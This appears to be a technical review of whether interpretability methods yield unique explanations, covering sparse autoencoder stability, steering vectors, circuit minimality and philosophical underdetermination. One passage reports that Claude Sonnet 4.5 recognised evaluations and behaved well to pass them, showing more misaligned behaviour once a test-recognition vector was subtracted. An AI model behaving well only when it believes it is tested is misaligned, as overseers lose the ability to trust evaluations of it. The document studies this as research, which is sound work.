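Researchers have no list of a language model's true features, so they can't check directly whether it meets these conditions. They can instead train an autoencoder again and see whether it finds the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, not the data or its order. They counted a feature as shared if the direction that detects it and the direction that writes it back each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding direction in the other run, where 1 means identical directions.

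Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders at each of several settings in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. Both studies used the same threshold but compared only the directions that write features back. The autoencoders were all TopK, which means they keep the *k* largest entries at each word and set the rest to zero.

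| Study | Model | Latents | Features that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% in a second run |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% in a second run |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, *k* = 64 | 16,384 | 52% in at least 95% of other runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, *k* = 64 | 8,192 | 64% in both other runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, *k* = 256 | 8,192 | 3% in both other runs |

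Agreement generally fell with more latents or a larger *k* and rose with longer training. The result in the last row is partly due to a failure of training, since only 21% of those latents were active often enough to analyse.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the many local optima where training can get stuck. Some runs may therefore simply fit worse than others, as with the weight pieces. But more training doesn't remove the disagreement. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of features that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion words and word fragments.

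Although there were many of these unstable features, removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to rare surface patterns, such as fragments of words. Their individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time. This resembles the Gaussian cloud, where the data determine the plane but not the axes within it.

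To test the comparison, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a given feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers still partly recovered those 20 features by grouping the examples in which only one unstable latent was active, so the data contained some of the information that ordinary training had missed.

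Features with close neighbours recurred across runs more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, thinking that every run would find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for rotation. The matched features were active on the same words, with a median correlation of 0.90, so they weren't accidental matches with a neighbour.

Two autoencoders can learn similar dictionaries but activate different features on the same input. Nelson and colleagues compared two autoencoders for Pythia-160M. Matched directions had an average similarity of 0.81, but only 40% of the features active in either autoencoder were active in both. Letting features take negative values raised this to 63%. A more powerful encoder, combined with training that kept co-occurring features apart, gave almost perfect agreement on one set of artificial data. On Pythia, it gave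 the most accurate reconstruction but only 38% agreement. The artificial data was built from known sparse features, so success there doesn't show that Pythia has such features too.

As with transcoders, stability isn't enough to show that the features are correct. Principal component analysis, which orders directions by how much the data vary along them, returns the same axes every time if the variances differ, but those axes need not match meaningful features. An older type of autoencoder in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83% of the activations' variance, compared with 89% for a TopK autoencoder of similar sparsity.

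### Sentiment and topic

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should state the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions they use, and the set of answers that fit the evidence equally well. They discuss sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. If the changes are varied enough, the method provably recovers each concept that changes, up to permutation and scaling.

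Now suppose that sentiment and topic always change together. For example, every pair might consist of a favourable film review and an unfavourable restaurant review. Let *a* be the direction for sentiment and *b* the direction for topic. Each pair shows only the sum *a* + *b*. For any vector *w*, the directions *a* + *w* and *b* − *w* have the same sum, so more pairs of this kind would not determine *a* and *b*. A few pairs of film reviews with opposite sentiments would reveal *a*, and subtracting it from the sum would give *b*.

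The remedy is a different kind of data, and the theory indicates which kind. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet, because only one is magnetised. They also point out that some tasks need more uniqueness than others. A classifier works equally well after any invertible linear mixing of the features, whereas editing one fact requires the individual feature. Steering may only need the right group of dimensions.

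### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To find one for politeness, they typically average the model's activations on prompts that ask for polite text and subtract the average for prompts that ask for rude text. This gives one vector for a given set of prompts. In *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) ask whether the model's behaviour is enough to identify that vector as the only politeness direction.

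Adding a small multiple α*v* of a direction *v* to the activations changes the output scores by about α*Jv*, where the matrix *J* describes how sensitive the outputs are to each activation. If another direction *v*₀ has no effect (*Jv*₀ = 0), then *v* and *v* + *v*₀ produce the same change. For example, if later layers use only the first of two activations, the vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) have the same steering effect. They would still give different results as measures of politeness, because the second vector gives weight to the activation that later layers don't use.

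The proof requires a direction that has no effect on the model's outputs for any of the prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect many such directions, since a model's outputs vary in relatively few ways, but they didn't measure this. A model with 4,000 activations and 50,000 possible next words has enough outputs for every direction to have some effect. If every direction did, the alternatives would be only nearly equivalent, and only for small changes.

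They tested three traits (formality, politeness and humour) in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They extracted each vector from 50 pairs of prompts, added a random perpendicular direction to it, and compared the texts that the original and altered vectors produced on 100 new prompts. They scored the texts using word lists and simple measures of style. The average difference was 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama, both below the 0.2 level under which a difference counts as negligible.

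This is weak evidence for the theorem. A random direction may still affect the model's output. More seriously, the random directions alone scored between 96% and 101% as high as the extracted vectors in the larger of the two runs. There is no reason to expect a random direction to make text more polite, so probably neither vector changed the scores much, or the word lists missed the change. Venkatesh and Kurapath had also predicted a high correlation between the scores from the two vectors, but in those runs it ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. The argument about directions that don't affect the output doesn't depend on these results, but how much real steering vectors can vary without changing their effect is still unknown.

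The paper lists four assumptions that could restore uniqueness but does not test them. The first two, independent non-Gaussian traits and a sparse steering vector, are familiar. The others are data from several settings in which only the real effect stays constant, and a known relationship between the vectors at different layers.

### Are there true features to recover?

When ICA separates recordings of several people talking at once, the speakers exist whether or not the method finds them. It is less clear what corresponds to the speakers in a trained network. Zhou and Klindt's hidden variables belong to the process that generated the data, and a network could recover those variables but still compute its answer from other combinations of them.

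Many interpretability researchers assume that a network's activations encode the state of internal computational variables, which later layers combine. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists this among the field's working assumptions. Sparse autoencoders add the assumption that each variable is a single direction and is rarely active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that an autoencoder can return a reconstruction even when the real features violate these assumptions, for instance by forming a curve.

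Some evidence suggests that trained networks contain structure to find. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the large group of stable features disappeared, although automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well. So the stability comes from something the model learned in training, not just from the autoencoder. But these repeatable patterns in the activations aren't necessarily separate variables that later layers use.

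One response is to set aside the idea of true features. Nelson and colleagues call an autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same features and activations, apart from order and sign. Researchers can estimate this without knowing the true features. Nelson and colleagues consider it a minimum requirement, since two runs that disagree can't both have found the true features. Joshi and colleagues also work without true concept labels, which nobody has, by asking what a representation allows a researcher to do.

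Assuming that true variables exist is reasonable when interventions show that later layers respond to one direction and not to nearby directions. It is less reasonable for the networks that add numbers around a circle. Two coordinates locate a point on the circle, but any rotated pair of axes works equally well. If later layers respond equally to all directions in that plane, the network has no preferred axes, and the feature is the whole plane rather than any single direction in it.

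## Which extra tests and constraints leave one explanation standing?

Recovering features uniquely requires either richer data or stronger assumptions about the features. Similarly, when several circuits or algorithms fit one network, researchers can run more tests on the network, accept fewer kinds of explanation, or train the network so that fewer explanations fit it.

### Why adding tests helps, and when it doesn't

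*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that if at least one allowed explanation answers every test exactly, adding tests never enlarges the set of explanations that fit. For the proof, let Z(μ) be the set of explanations that make no errors on a list of tests μ, and let μ′ be a longer list that includes all of μ. An explanation that makes no errors on μ′ also makes none on μ, so every member of Z(μ′) is in Z(μ). Dropping tests therefore cannot make an explanation unique.

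The proof doesn't guarantee that a useful explanation survives. The full network, treated as a circuit with nothing removed, passes every test. Enough tests may therefore eliminate every smaller circuit and leave only the full network, which simplifies nothing. This happened with the OR network in the first section, where only the full network survived the extra interventions.

The result also depends on an exact fit, which small circuits in language models rarely achieve. When errors are averaged across tests, an extra test can create a tie. Suppose explanation P has an error of 0.1 on the first test and Q has an error of 0.2. If a second test reverses these errors, both explanations average 0.15. Averaging can also readmit an explanation that had failed. If the limit is 0.1, an explanation with an error of 0.15 fails, but an error of 0.01 on an easy second test lowers its average to 0.08.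 Researchers can avoid this by requiring explanations to meet the limit on every test separately, because then an extra test can only exclude candidates.

### New inputs

The easiest extra test is to run the circuit and the full network on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. Experiments on small XOR networks, each with two hidden layers of two neurons, show how much this test can narrow down the candidates. The first network was trained on inputs with random noise added. Several of its circuits gave the right answer on all four combinations of 0 and 1. On noisy inputs, all the circuits sometimes disagreed with the full network, but the two best candidates were hard to tell apart. Inputs far outside the training data, such as (0, 10), didn't separate them either.

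The second network was trained with almost no noise. The tests did separate its candidate circuits, but they ranked them differently. One circuit was more robust to noise, while another did better far from the training data. Some circuits outperformed the full network on noisy inputs, which counts against them as explanations because a faithful circuit should also reproduce the network's mistakes. The training data covered little beyond the four XOR points, so the network's behaviour elsewhere was largely left to chance. A circuit's agreement with the network there is therefore weak evidence about how the network computes XOR.

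No choice of inputs can separate circuits that compute the same function everywhere, as two of the circuits in the hand-worked XOR network do.

### Guarantees for a whole region of inputs

However many inputs a researcher samples, a circuit may still fail between them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* addresses this with verification software, which can prove that a property holds throughout a continuous region. The circuit and the full network receive the same input *z*, and the software tries to prove that

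|circuit(*z*) − network(*z*)| ≤ δ for every *z* in the region,

where δ is the tolerance.

The paper tests this on four small image networks with between 8 and 72 removable parts. For each small batch of images, a search removed parts one at a time as long as the circuit stayed faithful. When the search checked only the images themselves, fewer than half of the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance for all slightly altered versions of those images, from 9.5% on a task about steering taxiing aircraft to 46.5% on photographs of everyday objects. When the search required a proof at every step, all the circuits stayed within the tolerance, and they were only slightly larger. For handwritten digits, the average circuit grew from 12.6 to 15.8 of the network's 31 neurons, and the time to find it rose from a third of a second to about ten minutes.

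A second guarantee, for ablation, requires the circuit to stay faithful under every combination of values that the discarded parts could have for inputs in the region. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found by setting those parts to zero or to an average met this standard.

Proofs rule out many circuits that pass sample-based tests. The experiments don't show how many circuits remain, because each search returned one circuit and removed parts in a fixed order. The paper acknowledges that the order affects the result.

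The choice of input region also affects which explanations a proof can rule out. One small network in the paper has three hidden units, *a* = ReLU(*x*), *b* = ReLU(*x*) and *c* = *x*, and its output is *a* − *b* + *c*, which always equals *x*. For inputs between 0 and 1, *a* alone and *c* alone each match the network exactly, so a proof over that region can't rule out either one. If the region also includes negative inputs, *a* alone fails because it returns 0 for those inputs, while *c* alone still matches.

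### Swaps along a direction that training has chosen

Interchange interventions test what happens inside the network. They eliminated two of the three readings of the hand-worked XOR network, but in the trained network, 159 minimal mappings passed the same test. In a language model, researchers also rarely know in advance which activations hold a variable. A common solution is *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction in a layer's activations so that swapping activations along it changes the output as the high-level algorithm predicts.

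Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a search can create a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their smallest example has an input *x* and three hidden units:

- *h*₁ = *x*
- *h*₂ = 0
- *h*₃ = *x*
- *y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The network copies *x* to the output through *h*₃. *h*₁ has no connection to the output, and *h*₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

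When the network runs on *x* = 1, swapping in the value of *h*₃ from *x* = 5 changes the output to 5, as expected. Swapping along the diagonal between *h*₁ and *h*₂ does the same. The two inputs differ by 4 in *h*₁, and the diagonal swap splits this difference equally, adding 2 to each of *h*₁ and *h*₂. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The diagonal swap works because *h*₁ differs between the inputs and *h*₂ can change the output, although neither carries *x* to the output in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues call the pathway through *h*₂ dormant.

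They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task. The S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal about the position of the repeated name. The researchers trained one direction in an MLP layer between the two groups of heads, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the task, and another in the running total that all components share. They then swapped activations along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders. In the table, a 100% fall in the logit difference means that the two names' logits are equal on average.

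| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Swaps that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The trained direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Makelov and colleagues recommend the check in the third row. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on anything later. If a direction loses most of its effect when researchers remove its component in those dimensions, it probably resembles the diagonal in the small example. Makelov and colleagues consider the direction in the running total faithful, partly because earlier work on the circuit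 had shown where the position signal should be.

### Is a dormant pathway an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check also rejects *h*₃, the direction everyone accepts. Removing the part of *h*₃'s direction that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this shorter direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

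That number depends on not rescaling the direction to its original length. If we rescale it, as Makelov and colleagues did, the swap gives exactly 5 and *h*₃ passes, but the diagonal also gives 5 when rescaled. Without rescaling, the diagonal gives 2.6, so it keeps more of its effect than *h*₃ does. In this network, we can't use the check to identify *h*₃ as the real pathway, with or without rescaling.

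There may be no fact about which explanation is correct. We can divide the hidden activations into three perpendicular directions: the diagonal, the other diagonal between *h*₁ and *h*₂, and *h*₃. Swapping activations along these directions changes the output by 4, −4 and 4, respectively. We can therefore describe the network as having a single pathway through *h*₃, or as having three pathways, two of which cancel. Wu and colleagues compare this to writing *x* as *x* − *x* + *x*. Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer can give the diagonal the role of *h*₃.

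Makelov and colleagues disagree with Wu and colleagues about real models. Makelov and colleagues point out that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix an MLP layer's activations with the running total. These are different components, so a researcher who treats components as real units can reject the rotation. Makelov and colleagues also find it implausible that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components contains a cancelling pair of representations. Wu and colleagues reply that such directions are facts about the network's geometry and that interpretability methods should be able to find them.

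Wu and colleagues also question whether the MLP direction is a convincing example, since swaps along it changed the answer only 4.2% of the time. Accuracies of about 85% are common in their own studies, so they interpret 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component needn't change the answer alone, because three components that each shift the score by half would change it together. Requiring high interchange accuracy would have ruled out this direction, but it could also rule out a component that does help produce the answer in combination with others.

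More puzzlingly, one direction in the MLP layer had a much larger effect than the whole layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has an opposing effect. By this reasoning, the rest of the MLP layer's activations offset the direction's effect by about 55 percentage points.

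Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this kind of excess to how researchers train the direction. Standard training rewards a larger effect, so it favours parts that can be swapped without also swapping the parts that oppose them. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, the most effective direction moves the output from 1 to about 9.3, although swapping every hidden activation moves it only to 5. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, those in the last layer before the output came close to that effect across fourteen models. An unusually large effect is therefore weak evidence that a direction is the right one. This also applies to the direction in the running total, whose effect of 140.7% exceeds the 123.6% for the whole running total.

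Capping the effect doesn't make the direction unique. In the small network, *h*₃, the diagonal, and a continuous family of other directions all move the output to exactly 5.

### Accepting only the smallest circuits

Instead of adding tests, researchers can accept fewer explanations, usually by preferring smaller circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of minimality and illustrates them with a network that has two binary inputs and six components:

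- *v*₁ = *x*₂
- *v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁
- *v*₄ = *v*₅ = *x*₁ XOR *x*₂
- *v*₆ = 0

The output is 1 if an odd number of the components are 1. The two copies of *x*₁ cancel, as do the two copies of *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, so the network returns *x*₂. Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 return *x*₂ on every input. The table shows how many of these 16 meet each standard, and roughly how many faithfulness checks it takes to find a circuit that meets it in a network with 72 components, the size of the largest network in the paper's experiments.

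| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Circuits that qualify | Checks with 72 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | 16 | 7 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | 8 | up to 2,628 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 5 | 72, under a condition explained below |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | 1 | up to 5 × 10²¹ by trying every circuit |

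The five subset-minimal circuits are {*v*₁} and the four pairs that combine *v*₂ or *v*₃ with *v*₄ or *v*₅. Each pair works because *x*₁ XOR (*x*₁ XOR *x*₂) is *x*₂. The circuits differ in mechanism, since {*v*₁} reads the answer directly from the second input and the pairs reconstruct it from an intermediate result. Requiring only that nothing more can be removed from a circuit therefore leaves five candidates, while requiring the smallest circuit leaves only {*v*₁}.

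That success is fragile. Add two more components that copy *x*₂. The copies cancel each other, so the network still returns *x*₂, but either copy can now do the job alone. Three circuits tie for smallest, and as with A and B in the OR network, no preference based only on the network's structure can choose between them. (Adding a single copy wouldn't work, because it would cancel *v*₁ and change the output.)

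### The cost of finding a minimal circuit

A search that removes one component at a time can stop too early. In the network with output *a* − *b* + *c*, removing any one of the three units changes the output, so the search keeps all of them. It never tests removing *a* and *b* together, even though *c* alone gives the same output.

This can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful. One pass through the components then reaches a subset-minimal circuit. The paper proves that this condition holds under two requirements. First, the circuit must stay faithful for every input in a region and for every value the discarded parts can take in a region at least as large. Second, any values that different parts can take separately must also be possible together. The second requirement is strong, because parts that read the same input often can't vary independently.

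Finding the smallest circuit is harder. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks every circuit. Under the same condition, the smallest circuit is the smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set. In the OR network, the only blocking set is {A, B}. Either {A} or {B} meets the requirement, so the method finds the right size but leaves the original tie between them.

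Computational complexity limits all of these searches. The paper cites Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) as evidence that finding explanations with formal guarantees is often intractable. It also takes from their work the quasi-minimal standard and a fast search for it, which repeatedly halves the range of components to consider. Choosing the smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set is NP-complete, so no known method solves all cases quickly, although modern software can often solve the problem in practice. Even a single exact check over a continuous region is NP-hard for ReLU networks. The experiments therefore limited each check to 45 seconds, and some checks ended without an answer.

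Proving that a circuit is unique takes more work than finding it. The certified circuits in the 72-component network had 19 components on average. There are about 10¹⁷ sets of that size, and a proof that one is unique must rule out all the others, either one at a time or in groups.

### Shorter descriptions and better explanations

The number of components is a crude measure of simplicity. An alternative is *description length*, the number of bits needed to write down an explanation plus the bits needed to correct its errors. With this measure, we can fairly compare a short explanation that makes some mistakes with a longer one that makes none. {*v*₁} would also have a shorter description length than the pairs, which have more parts to describe.

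Description length depends on the language. XOR takes one step in a language that can express "exactly one input is 1". With only AND, OR and NOT, it takes several steps to express "at least one input is 1, but not both". Translating between two general programming languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for long programs. For three-step algorithms, that amount can easily exceed the difference in length between two rivals. Even in an agreed language, description length can't decide between two identical copies of a component, because their descriptions are equally long.

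Philosophers of science also value other qualities in an explanation, such as how much it unifies. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) developed such criteria for mechanistic interpretability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats these qualities as restrictions on the allowed explanations, or as preferences among them, and warns that they don't always leave a single explanation. An explanation of the name movers that also covers their behaviour in ordinary text is better than one that covers only the "Mary and John" task. But if one candidate is simpler and another covers more behaviour, the choice depends on how much weight the researcher gives each quality.

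Compact proofs, which Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024, make part of this judgement measurable. Researchers rate an explanation by the accuracy they can guarantee with it and the length of the proof, as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues did with the accounts of the card-shuffling networks.

A proof about the whole network has to account for redundant pathways. To prove that the OR network returns X, we must show that its output is 0 when X is 0, which means checking both A and B, so neither {A} nor {B} is enough on its own. But when X is 1, we can cite either A or B, so there are still two proofs of equal length. Compact proofs can also leave a choice between a short proof with a weak guarantee and a longer one with a strong guarantee. At the extreme, checking every input gives the best possible guarantee but doesn't explain how the network works.

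### A circuit that is unique at one tolerance

Almost every test used in practice allows some error, and the amount allowed can determine whether a circuit is unique. For example, *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) studies a published simulation of the part of a fly's nerve cord that produces walking. The simulation's wiring comes from a connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections. It is not a trained network, but researchers look for circuits in it the same way, by silencing the other neurons and checking whether the behaviour survives.

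The simulator has 4,604 neurons. Earlier researchers had reduced it to 148: one neuron that receives the starting signal, 144 motor neurons and three interneurons, which connect other neurons. Mahdavi and colleagues measured how much a score for rhythmic motor activity fell when they kept only a given circuit. They averaged the drop over 32 random parameter settings that their search had not used.

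| Interneurons kept | Average loss | Tolerance of 0.05 | Tolerance of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published three | 0.017 | passes | passes |
| Two of the three, plus neuron 86 | 0.078 | fails | passes |
| A different set of four | 0.090 | fails | passes |
| Any two of the published three | 0.912 | fails | fails |

At a tolerance of 0.05, the published circuit is the only one of its size that the researchers found. At 0.10, there are at least three circuits with 148 or 149 neurons. Raising the tolerance can only add circuits, because those that already passed still pass, whereas adding tests can only remove them.

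A part that is necessary in one circuit may not be necessary in another. The last row shows that removing any one of the three interneurons destroys the rhythm, but neuron 86 can replace one of them well enough to pass at the looser tolerance.

Whether a neuron is needed also depends on whether the circuit must pass in every setting or only on average. The published circuit's loss was 0.332 in one of the 32 settings, so it would fail the worst-case test at either tolerance. Adding neuron 86 to the published three reduces the worst loss to 0.004, and this was the only candidate tested that passed on both the average and the worst case at 0.05.

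Mahdavi and colleagues don't claim that the published circuit is unique in the whole simulator. There are about 15 billion ways to choose three interneurons, and they tested very few of them. Five of their seven searches ended with 148 neurons. Three of those found the published set, and two found the version with neuron 86, which had passed at the looser setting that the searches used.

### Training networks that have fewer explanations

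If several explanations fit equally well because of the network itself, another option is to train a different network. *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* (Srinivas) proposes constraining training, for example by requiring the network's function to be smooth. The argument starts from gradients, which many methods use to explain models. A gradient measures how quickly the output changes with the input. The functions *x* and *x* + 0.01 sin(1000*x*) are equal at infinitely many points, including *x* = 0, but their gradients at 0 are 1 and 11. A smoothness constraint excludes the second function and makes the gradient less arbitrary.

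Srinivas suggests that similar constraints could make internal features less arbitrary, but doesn't say which ones would work and reports no measurements of the effect. Smoothness of the output can't be enough. In the hand-worked XOR network, merging h1 and h3 into one neuron doesn't change the function, so the versions with one and two counting neurons are equally smooth.

Some weight penalties can distinguish these versions. Suppose we scale each counting neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to minimise the penalty. Ordinary weight decay adds up the squares of the weights. For the counting neurons, that total is 2.83 whether one neuron does all the counting or two share it equally, so weight decay does not favour merging them. L1 regularisation adds up the absolute values of the weights, which total 2.83 for one neuron and 4 for two, so it favours a single neuron.

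L1 regularisation favours solutions without duplicate circuits, but training may not reach them. A network can learn two copies of a circuit early in training, and merging them may then require a coordinated change in several weights. In the experiments on small Boolean networks, L1 regularisation correlated only weakly with uniqueness. Training on several tasks at once was more effective in separate experiments by Méloux and colleagues.

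Weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero, apply a stronger constraint, because fewer connections allow fewer possible circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) judged the method largely by how small the pruned circuits were for a given level of performance. That doesn't measure uniqueness, because another circuit may be equally small. The OR network, for example, has only four connections but still has two smallest circuits. The later evidence that some pruned circuits don't match the model's own computations is another reason not to treat small size as proof that a circuit is the right one.

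Chen and colleagues' search could supply a measurement that is still missing, a comparison of how many different circuits pass the same tests in sparse and dense transformers. Researchers would train one transformer of each kind to the same accuracy, then prune each repeatedly with a penalty for reusing connections. They would also need to match the faithfulness tolerance and the share of connections each circuit keeps, because a difference in either could change the count even if the number of mechanisms were the same.

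## Does interpretability need a unique explanation?

Even strict tests often leave more than one explanation. When Méloux and colleagues repeated their search on many small networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. How much this matters depends on what an explanation is for, and philosophers have long disagreed about that.

### Realists, pragmatists and pluralists

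A *realist* holds that a trained network carries out one particular algorithm, and that researchers have more work to do if several candidates survive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes mechanistic interpretability as a type of scientific realism for this reason. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, find the same attitude in reviews of the field, which refer to "ground truth network features" and "carving neural networks at their joints". The work on card-shuffling networks gives some support to realism, because the third team's account reconciled the main observations behind the two earlier algorithms.

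Méloux and colleagues suggest that people also expect a single explanation for psychological reasons, since they prefer one coherent story and want a definite conclusion. These preferences may explain why researchers expect uniqueness, but they aren't evidence for or against a network having a unique explanation.

A *pragmatist* asks only that an explanation help people predict and control the network. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a related view of science, constructive empiricism, in 1980. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, he held that science aims for theories whose claims about observable phenomena are all true. A scientist can use such a theory without believing its claims about unobservable things.

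In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should be pragmatic. Their team at Google DeepMind had hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks but made disappointing progress. One obstacle was self-repair, which prevents clean results from causal interventions. The team now judges its progress by proxy tasks, measurable problems in current models that stand in for a more distant goal.

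Their main example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on a set of existing tests. The model was good at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues emphasise that the vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and that the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

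A *pluralist* holds that different purposes call for different explanations, and that several can be correct at once. The philosopher Angela Potochnik argues that the world is too complex for one comprehensive explanation, so scientists simplify it in different ways for different ends. The neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis are a well-known example. For the "Mary and John" task, we can describe the problem the model solves (output the name that occurs only once), the procedure it follows, or the attention heads that carry it out, and all three descriptions can be correct together.

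Williams and colleagues make the same point with an example from biology. An account of a brain circuit treats a neuron's firing as a simple step, but the firing can itself be explained by channels that let ions through the cell's membrane. Neither account is more real than the other. They apply this to sparse autoencoders, whose features split into finer ones depending on the experimenter's choices. This splitting seems like a failure only if we assume that a network has one natural set of parts.

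### Temporary and permanent underdetermination

Philosophers say that evidence *underdetermines* a theory when it also supports a rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The shopper could have bought, for example, eight apples and one orange, or six apples and two oranges. This underdetermination is temporary, because if we learn that the shopper bought eight pieces of fruit, only six apples and two oranges fit the evidence.

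Other cases seem to be permanent. Newton believed that the universe as a whole was at rest, but his laws make exactly the same predictions if it is moving at a constant velocity, so no observation from inside the universe could show which is true.

Much of the underdetermination in neural networks is temporary in principle, because researchers can perform any intervention they like. If two explanations predict different results for some intervention, performing it will refute at least one of them. The underdetermination is permanent when the explanations predict the same result for every possible intervention, as the AND and OR readings of a single gate do. In practice, even temporary underdetermination can last a long time, because there may be far too many competing explanations to test.

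Evidence may also favor one of two explanations that do equally well on every test of one task. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that two theories with the same observable consequences can still differ in how well evidence supports them, for instance because only one follows from a more general theory that has its own support. The copy-suppression account of GPT-2 has roughly this kind of support, because it covers ordinary web text as well as the "Mary and John" task.

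The physicist Pierre Duhem described another form of the problem, which philosophers call holist underdetermination. A hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is false, but not which one. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but Vulcan does not exist, and general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

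Interchange interventions have this problem too, because they test an algorithm and a mapping together. If a swap gives the wrong output, a researcher can abandon the algorithm or look for the variable in other activations. Sutter and colleagues' result implies that the second option is nearly always available if the mapping is unrestricted. A failed swap therefore counts against an algorithm only if the researcher has decided beforehand which mappings are acceptable.

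### Are two circuits like two versions of mechanics?

Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations of a network to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which they say posit different entities but make identical predictions. They use the comparison to ask whether a unique explanation is achievable.

Consider a 2 kg mass on a spring of stiffness *k*, at a distance *x* from its resting position. The Lagrangian formulation describes the mass by its position and velocity *v*, and starts from its kinetic energy minus its potential energy:

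L = *v*² − *kx*²/2.

The Hamiltonian formulation uses position and momentum *p*, which is 2*v* here, and starts from the total energy:

H = *p*²/4 + *kx*²/2.

Both descriptions give an acceleration of −*kx*/2. A velocity of 3 metres per second corresponds to a momentum of 6 units, and halving the momentum gives the velocity again, so we can translate either description into the other without losing information.

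Barrett, in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, shows that this holds for a broad class of well-behaved systems. Translating a model into the other formulation and back returns the original model, and the particles follow the same paths in both. Even so, Barrett finds that the two theories are equivalent under one natural way of defining them and inequivalent under two others. North (2019), in *Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, argues that the mathematical and metaphysical differences may be large enough to make them distinct theories. Curiel (2014), in *Classical mechanics is Lagrangian; It is not Hamiltonian*, goes further, arguing that one formulation is the more natural framework for classical systems.

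The comparison makes rival circuits seem more equivalent than they are. Each formulation of mechanics describes the whole system, whereas the circuits {A} and {B} in the OR network each leave out a node. Someone who knows only {A} can't work out from it that B exists. Setting A or B by hand can also distinguish the two circuits, because they predict different results. No measurement of the mass on the spring could distinguish the two formulations.

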